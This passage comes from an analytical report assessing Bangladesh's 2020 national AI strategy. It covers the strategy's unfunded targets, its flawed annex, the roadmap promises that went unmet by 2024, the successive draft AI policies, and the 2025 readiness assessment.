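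The drafters may have seen superintelligence discussed as a policy problem. Parts of their chapter on challenges closely resemble *AI Policy Challenges* (Davey, 2018), a list published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Both texts discuss people giving up control to machines in parts of their lives, and then say it is unclear what relationships people will form with AI. Davey ends with superintelligence and some researchers' view that it could threaten human survival. The strategy's chapter leaves that out. However, the institute has revised its page since 2018, so the drafters may have seen a different version. Both texts may instead draw on another source.

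### Start-ups and industry

The strategy's other numerical target is in the start-up pillar, under which the government would fund and accelerate 1,000 AI start-ups within five years, or 200 a year. According to the same page, Bangladeshis were launching about 200 digital start-ups of every kind each year, and about 1,000 existed at the end of 2018. To meet the target with new companies, either every new digital start-up would have to work on AI or the number of launches would have to rise sharply. The strategy doesn't define an "AI-based" start-up, so the government could also count existing companies that added AI to their products, and a loose enough definition would make the target easy to meet.

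The roadmap's schedule makes the target of 1,000 companies even harder to reach. The ICT Division spends 2020–21 on a partnership strategy, a procurement policy and fundraising, and the planning ministry leads budget allocation in 2021–22. Direct support for companies begins only in 2022–23, with help assessing their needs, and money for expansion comes a year later. If support started on time, officials would have three years to reach all 1,000, or about 333 a year.

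The procurement policy is probably the pillar's best idea, because a young company selling software for crop advice or hospital queues needs a first large customer, and the government was an obvious one. The strategy gives no details of the policy, such as a share of contracts for small firms or faster payment. It also proposes a National AI Marketplace for 2023–24 without explaining what people would buy there or how it would relate to the two marketplaces in the skills pillar.

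The industrialisation pillar consists mainly of the sector plans, prototypes and large-scale rollout that were meant to produce projects in the seven priority sectors. Its aims also include new industrial zones and more foreign investment, but the roadmap has no steps for either. Officials may import "advanced devices, parts, modules" for the prototypes in 2022–23, which is practical but fits poorly with the strategy's argument that Bangladesh should stop relying on imported machinery.

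### The missing budget

The first aim of the start-up pillar is a "national budget for AI development and implementation". The strategy doesn't set this budget, give a cost for any pillar, or specify how much should come from the government, companies or foreign donors. The roadmaps leave these decisions to 2021–22 for start-ups and the sector plans, and to 2022–23 for research.

The annex makes the omission more obvious because, under the title "Funded Strategies", it lists what other governments had committed: $21.6 million in Australia, $95 million in Canada, $1.75 billion in France and $1.95 billion in South Korea. Even the smallest of these sums would have helped show how much funding the plans needed. If Bangladesh had spent $21.6 million entirely on its 1,000 start-ups, each would have received $21,600, with nothing left for the research centre, the training institute or the data centres.

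The annex is too unreliable for much more than that. Its table is introduced as covering "nine governments with fully funded AI strategies", word for word as in Dutton's report, but it has 28 entries, including countries that had only begun to draft a strategy. Its GDP figures are in the wrong units, so Germany's economy appears as $3.99 billion, not much more than the $3.38 billion listed for its AI strategy. For India, the funding column gives $957 billion by 2035, but that figure is a forecast by the consultancy Accenture, reported by IndBiz (2017), of what AI could add to the Indian economy.

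By Dutton's definitions, Bangladesh's strategy is a "guiding document", which sets objectives without funding them. Nine of the 18 strategies he covered were guiding documents, and five of those nine governments, including China's and Japan's, had already started to implement theirs. Unfunded strategies can therefore lead to action if they are funded later. But guiding documents usually leave the details for later, while Bangladesh's has 29 dated steps and two numerical targets, which nobody could schedule realistically without knowing what they would cost.

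A published cost wouldn't have guaranteed the money either. Rwanda estimated that its 2023 AI policy would cost $76.5 million over five years, so officials knew how much they needed, but the country had raised only $1.2 million as of that year, according to Pursuit's *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*.

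## What was carried out between 2020 and the 2024 draft policy

The government had visibly carried out little of the strategy by the middle of 2024. Of the 29 roadmap steps, 24 were due by the end of fiscal year 2023–24 on 30 June, about five weeks before Sheikh Hasina's government fell. Some of the promised results appeared, but they were late, came from other programmes or were under way before the strategy existed.

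| Promise | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Task Force | 2020 | No evidence found |
| National AI Research Center | 2021–22 | No evidence found |
| National AI Training Institute | 2021–22 | No evidence found |
| AI in the curriculum | 2022–23 | Partly done, in technical education, under a UNDP-supported programme |
| 50,000 people trained in emerging technologies | Within five years | Unverified |
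| 1,000 AI start-ups funded and accelerated | Within five years | Unverified |
| Top-grade data centre | 2021–22 | Under way before the strategy |
| High-performance computing | 2021–22 | Partly done, in January 2026 |
| Countrywide 5G | 2021–22 | Not done, judging by connections in 2025 |
| Data privacy law | 2020–21 | Not done by May 2025 |

### The missing institutions

A lack of evidence casts more doubt on some of these bodies than on others. A training institute needs a building, teachers and students, which would be unlikely to all go unnoticed, but a task force could have met a few times without publicity.

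The ICT Division's 2024 draft policy is better evidence. In the copy on the blog Digital Mahbub, the division proposes a National Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence to coordinate and monitor AI projects, which had been the obvious job for the task force. It also proposes AI research centres in all public and private universities and a research hub under the University Grants Commission. A government that already had a national research centre might still want these, but it would normally explain how the old and new bodies fitted together, and the draft contains no such explanation.

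### Curricula and trainees

AI made the most progress in the curriculum in technical education. UNDP's *Empowering Youth With Digital Skills and AI* reports 28 new curricula in fields such as robotics, AI and green technologies, of which the Bangladesh Technical Education Board had approved 16. UNDP doesn't specify how many of them concern AI. It also mentions a 2025 event, so some approvals may have come after the strategy's deadline. UNDP supported the work and credits the design to a Future of Work team and public training institutes.

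Palak had promised something broader in New Delhi, where he spoke of adding AI to the curriculum from school to college. Honda, Ahmed and Ramesh Vasudevan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Education Across Bangladesh*, cite an April 2025 draft of the UNESCO readiness assessment, which called the use of AI in education "nascent" and noted a lack of structured AI curricula. They also interviewed 11 people from government, business and education, but nobody from the ICT Division. They may therefore have missed some of the division's projects, but they would probably have heard of a national school curriculum in AI.

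The training target of 50,000 is so loosely defined that a claim to have met it would prove little. In *Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Information Technology (IT) Service Sector*, Khatun and Nawrin (2021) report that the country produces more than 10,000 IT graduates a year. If officials counted all of them as trained in emerging technologies, Bangladesh would reach 50,000 in five years without adding any courses. Khatun and Nawrin also found, 20 months after the strategy came out, that re-skilling was "nearly absent" in the IT industry and that university courses did not match what employers wanted. Garment workers had little reason to expect more retraining than software companies gave their own staff.

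The start-up target is just as vague. Checking it properly would require a list of the companies, how much money each received and from which programme.

### Computing, 5G and the privacy law

The data centre is the clearest case of the strategy promising something already in progress. Draft version 3.0, on the Bangladesh Computer Council's website, lists a Tier-IV data centre among investments the country had made, so the ICT Division cannot reasonably credit it to a plan published later.

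High-performance computing took much longer. The Daily Star's *Govt launches shared GPU cloud to boost AI, research* describes the first shared government facility with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training AI models. It has more than 20 Nvidia Volta-generation chips and can perform up to 2,240 trillion calculations a second (teraflops) for AI work. That is enough for teaching, research projects and small models, and the announcement refers to "small-scale" simulations. Universities, companies and individuals can apply to use the facility.

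Dhaka Tribune's *Bangladesh expands high-performance computing for research and AI* adds that the chips were "long-unused". So the state already owned at least part of what researchers needed, but for some time nobody had connected it to a system they could use. The launch came in January 2026, under a different government and three and a half years after the end of the year given in the roadmap. Money was probably not the main obstacle, because the state already had the expensive part.

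The strongest evidence on 5G is indirect. BSS's *First national AI readiness assessment report unveiled* (2025) lists unstable internet connections and power supply outside Dhaka among Bangladesh's continuing problems. It therefore seems unlikely that the country had a nationwide 5G network more than three years earlier, although parts of it may have had 5G by then.

The roadmap set a deadline of 2020–21 for the privacy law, with enforcement to follow in 2022–23. In May 2025 the government was still consulting the public on a draft Personal Data Protection Ordinance, according to Honda and colleagues. They list the ICT Division as the responsible agency, so the job had apparently moved from the statistics bureau. Under the roadmap, the law should already have been in force by July 2023. Biometric Update's *Bangladesh eyes inclusive DPI, AI ecosystem to leverage sustainable devt* reports strong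 calls that month for a body to oversee personal data, after birth and death records leaked from a government website.

### Outside help and early reviews

The US Commerce Department's notice of its video conference on the strategy omits the year. The conference was in March, and its online format fits 2021 or later better than the first weeks of the pandemic, but this is a guess. CLDP, the department's legal development programme, also invited speakers from Amazon Web Services and Microsoft to explain how Bangladesh could become a better place for AI businesses. In the notice, CLDP openly stated the American interest in keeping data moving freely across borders and sparing US technology companies "cumbersome restrictions". Bangladeshi officials could have learned a lot from the meeting, but the country was about to write its first privacy law and also needed advice from people outside the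 cloud industry.

*Strategy Primer for the Future of Digital in Bangladesh* (Jahangir, Safir and Ahmed, 2021) gives a better idea of how much weight the AI strategy carried. It sets out a plan for the digital economy and was written in close collaboration with the ICT Division. Experts from the division and a2i took part in the six online workshops in November 2020. The primer names two main policy documents as its basis, the government's long-term plan for 2021–2041 and the National ICT Policy of 2018. The AI strategy is not one of them, although it came from the same division, was eight months old at the time of the workshops, and would have been relevant to subjects the primer covered, such as start-ups and digital skills.

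Khatun and Nawrin did include the strategy in their policy review a year later, but listed it among policies with an indirect impact on the IT sector. They summarised its six pillars and reported no results from them.

### Palak's later statements

The clearest records of Palak's later views on AI come from late 2023 and 2024. In November 2023 he spoke at a two-day conference on AI and digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as digital identity that other services can build on. Biometric Update reports that he praised what Digital Bangladesh had achieved and argued for a "Smart Bangladesh Stack", which would offer many ways to verify a person's identity by 2041. He also argued for using AI responsibly. By then the five-year AI strategy had less than two years left, and the goal he described was 18 years away.

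Palak said more about ethics at a consultation for the UNESCO readiness assessment, apparently in the first half of 2024. The Daily Star's *AI's ethical challenges require a multifaceted approach* reports that he wanted AI to narrow digital divides rather than worsen inequality, and called for policy frameworks, regulation and international cooperation.

In 2024, Palak announced a "government brain", or "G Brain", at an event of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. In ITU's *AI Governance Day*, he calls it Bangladesh's "most ambitious initiative". He also described a start-up that had made a digital twin of him, which he found "fascinating and eye-opening", and warned about a recent fake photograph of a cyclone's aftermath. He said such fakes could damage public safety and the credibility of institutions, and asked for ethical guidelines and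 rules.

G Brain is hard to assess because the ITU account gives no budget or timetable and doesn't describe what G Brain would do. The name suggests a system to support government decisions. The 2020 strategy had planned some similar systems, including a national digital assistant for citizens and a dashboard to guide policymakers, both of which would have needed reliable data from many ministries. Digital Mahbub's copy of the 2024 draft policy doesn't mention G Brain, which is surprising for the division's most ambitious project.

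In 2019 Palak talked about what AI could do for humanity and how schools would prepare students for it. By 2024 he was also talking about inequality, fake images and the need for regulation. Some of this shift probably reflects his audiences, since people at a UNESCO consultation expect to hear about ethics. AI had also changed, and a minister in 2019 had much less reason to worry about convincing fake photographs. Palak's remarks on regulation were sensible, but he isn't reported to have explained what had become of the guidelines for algorithms that his own division had scheduled for 2023–24.

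Police arrested Palak in August 2024, after the government fell, and prosecutors have since charged him.

### The 2024 draft policy and the promised law

The 2024 draft policy describes the strategy briefly and favorably. According to Digital Mahbub's copy of the draft, the strategy lays the "foundation" for using AI and managing its risks, and the new policy "reaffirms" the government's commitment. The draft does not list the steps that were completed or explain those that were missed. Honda and colleagues also describe the policy as building on the strategy and giving it a structured framework for implementation.

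A later passage lists what the National AI Strategy "will include": ethics guidelines, rules on data retention, certification standards, a legal framework for access to data and a framework for intellectual property. The ICT Division wrote about its four-year-old strategy as if much of it was still unwritten. The list also closely matches the broader framework that Chambers and Partners described in its 2024 guide. That framework doesn't appear in the 2020 roadmaps, so the guide may have drawn on an early version of the policy.

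The draft expands the priority sectors from seven to ten. The strategy's own text wrongly gives the original number as eight, and Honda and colleagues, who also count eight, name only the environment and science as additions. The third addition covers telecommunications, data governance and surveillance. Under that heading, AI would analyse "various surveillance feeds" to detect targets and raise alerts. The draft also commits to upholding human rights and human oversight, but it doesn't specify who could authorise such surveillance or how a person could challenge it. This was a serious gap because no privacy law was in force.

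In other ways the draft improved on the strategy. The new centre would track projects against performance indicators, a committee would monitor ethics in public and private organisations, and regular audits would check compliance. But the draft still gave no budget, and it replaced the dated steps with a request that each ministry set its own "time-bound" goals. The 2020 roadmaps were badly ordered, but outsiders could use them to see what was late.

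In March 2024 the government also promised an AI law by September, The Business Standard reported on the 21st. The country did not yet have a settled AI policy, and the government fell in August, before the deadline. Honda and colleagues' October 2025 survey of relevant laws and policies lists no AI act, although that year's draft cybersecurity ordinance included provisions on AI.

### Was politics to blame?

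Wasif wrote in January 2026 that "almost none" of the strategy's roadmaps had materialised. He attributed the failure partly to political disruption but more to the lack of binding institutional commitments. He didn't assess each promise individually, but the record above mostly supports his conclusion.

The dates also support his point about politics. The fall of the government could have prevented the five steps planned for 2024–25, but not the 24 that were already due. A change of minister cannot be the reason either, because Palak was in charge of the ICT Division throughout those four years. By 2024 the ITU listed him as minister of state for the whole Ministry of Posts, Telecommunications and Information Technology. The ministry and the division were supposed to lead 19 of the 29 steps between them.

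COVID-19 is a better explanation for the first year or two, though Wasif doesn't discuss it. The pandemic reached Bangladesh in March 2020, the month on the strategy's cover, and the government had more urgent things to do. However, most of the steps for 2020–21 were writing strategies and policies, which people can do from home, and the ICT Division's experts attended six online workshops on the digital economy that November. The pandemic also doesn't explain why so little had appeared by 2024.

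Wasif's own explanation is plausible but harder to prove. The strategy had no budget, and it is unclear whether anyone above the ICT Division had approved it, so other ministries had little reason to treat its deadlines as binding. Other countries' experience suggests that formal approval wouldn't have been enough. Pursuit reports that the AI ethics council in Indonesia's 2020 strategy still doesn't exist, and neither does the Responsible AI Office that Ghana promised in 2023. Rwanda approved its policy and estimated the cost, but its office hasn't opened either. These failures all happened without the collapse of a government, which supports Wasif's argument about politics. But Rwanda had made a stronger commitment than Bangladesh and still fell short, so money and trained staff probably matter at least as much as a plan's legal status.

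### Conditions in 2025

The readiness assessment is the most thorough review of Bangladesh's position after the strategy's five years. The ICT Division, a2i, UNESCO and UNDP launched it on 20 November 2025, and UNDP's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025) presents it as part of UNESCO's work on the ethics of AI. According to Wasif, more than 60 countries have used the same method, and the Bangladeshi report recommends 15 priority actions.

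The assessment measures conditions in 2025. It does not estimate what they would have been without the strategy, and some problems might have been worse. But several of its findings concern problems that the roadmaps were supposed to have fixed by then.

BSS reports limited high-performance computing capacity, and Wasif cites a scarcity of GPUs. The shared cloud opened two months later and would have helped only a little. Wasif's summary also mentions outdated curricula and "nearly absent" teaching on AI ethics. *Bangladesh's AI Readiness* (2026), a separate study of universities, industry and government, reached similar conclusions about curricula and computing, and found that students and teachers lacked consistent access to training.

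Data may be the most serious weakness, because the public services in the strategy depend on it. Jahangir writes in *How ready is Bangladesh for the era of AI?* that the assessment found poor data availability and open-data governance, and systems that don't work well together. The roadmap had scheduled common data standards for 2022–23. He also points to the failure to build large open datasets in Bangla, which the strategy's research pillar had no plan for. Jahangir co-wrote the 2021 primer and belongs to a UNESCO network of AI ethics experts, but his article is an opinion column and he chose the findings that suited his case.

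The two accounts differ on public trust. BSS reports high public confidence in the government's digital services, while Jahangir writes that the assessment points to declining trust in public digital systems. Both may be right, since confidence can be high but falling. BSS also says the country has a strong foundation in digital governance. Most of that foundation came from Digital Bangladesh, before any AI strategy was drafted.

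### The next draft

The government never finalised the 2024 draft, according to The Daily Star's *Draft AI policy targets innovation, better public services*. The interim government that replaced Hasina's wrote a new draft for 2026–2030, with plans for a large language model in Bangla and a national computing strategy. According to DigiBanglaTech's *Draft National AI Policy Released for Public Review and Feedback*, it would require impact assessments for high-risk systems and ban social scoring and mass surveillance, a sharp change from the surveillance plans of 2024. Voters elected a new government in February 2026. In July, its minister for telecommunications and IT, Fakir Mahbub Anam, said a policy was still being prepared, according to BSS's *Bangladesh formulating human-centric national AI Policy* (2026). MEA Tech Watch's *World Bank* (2026) described it as under development on 7 August.
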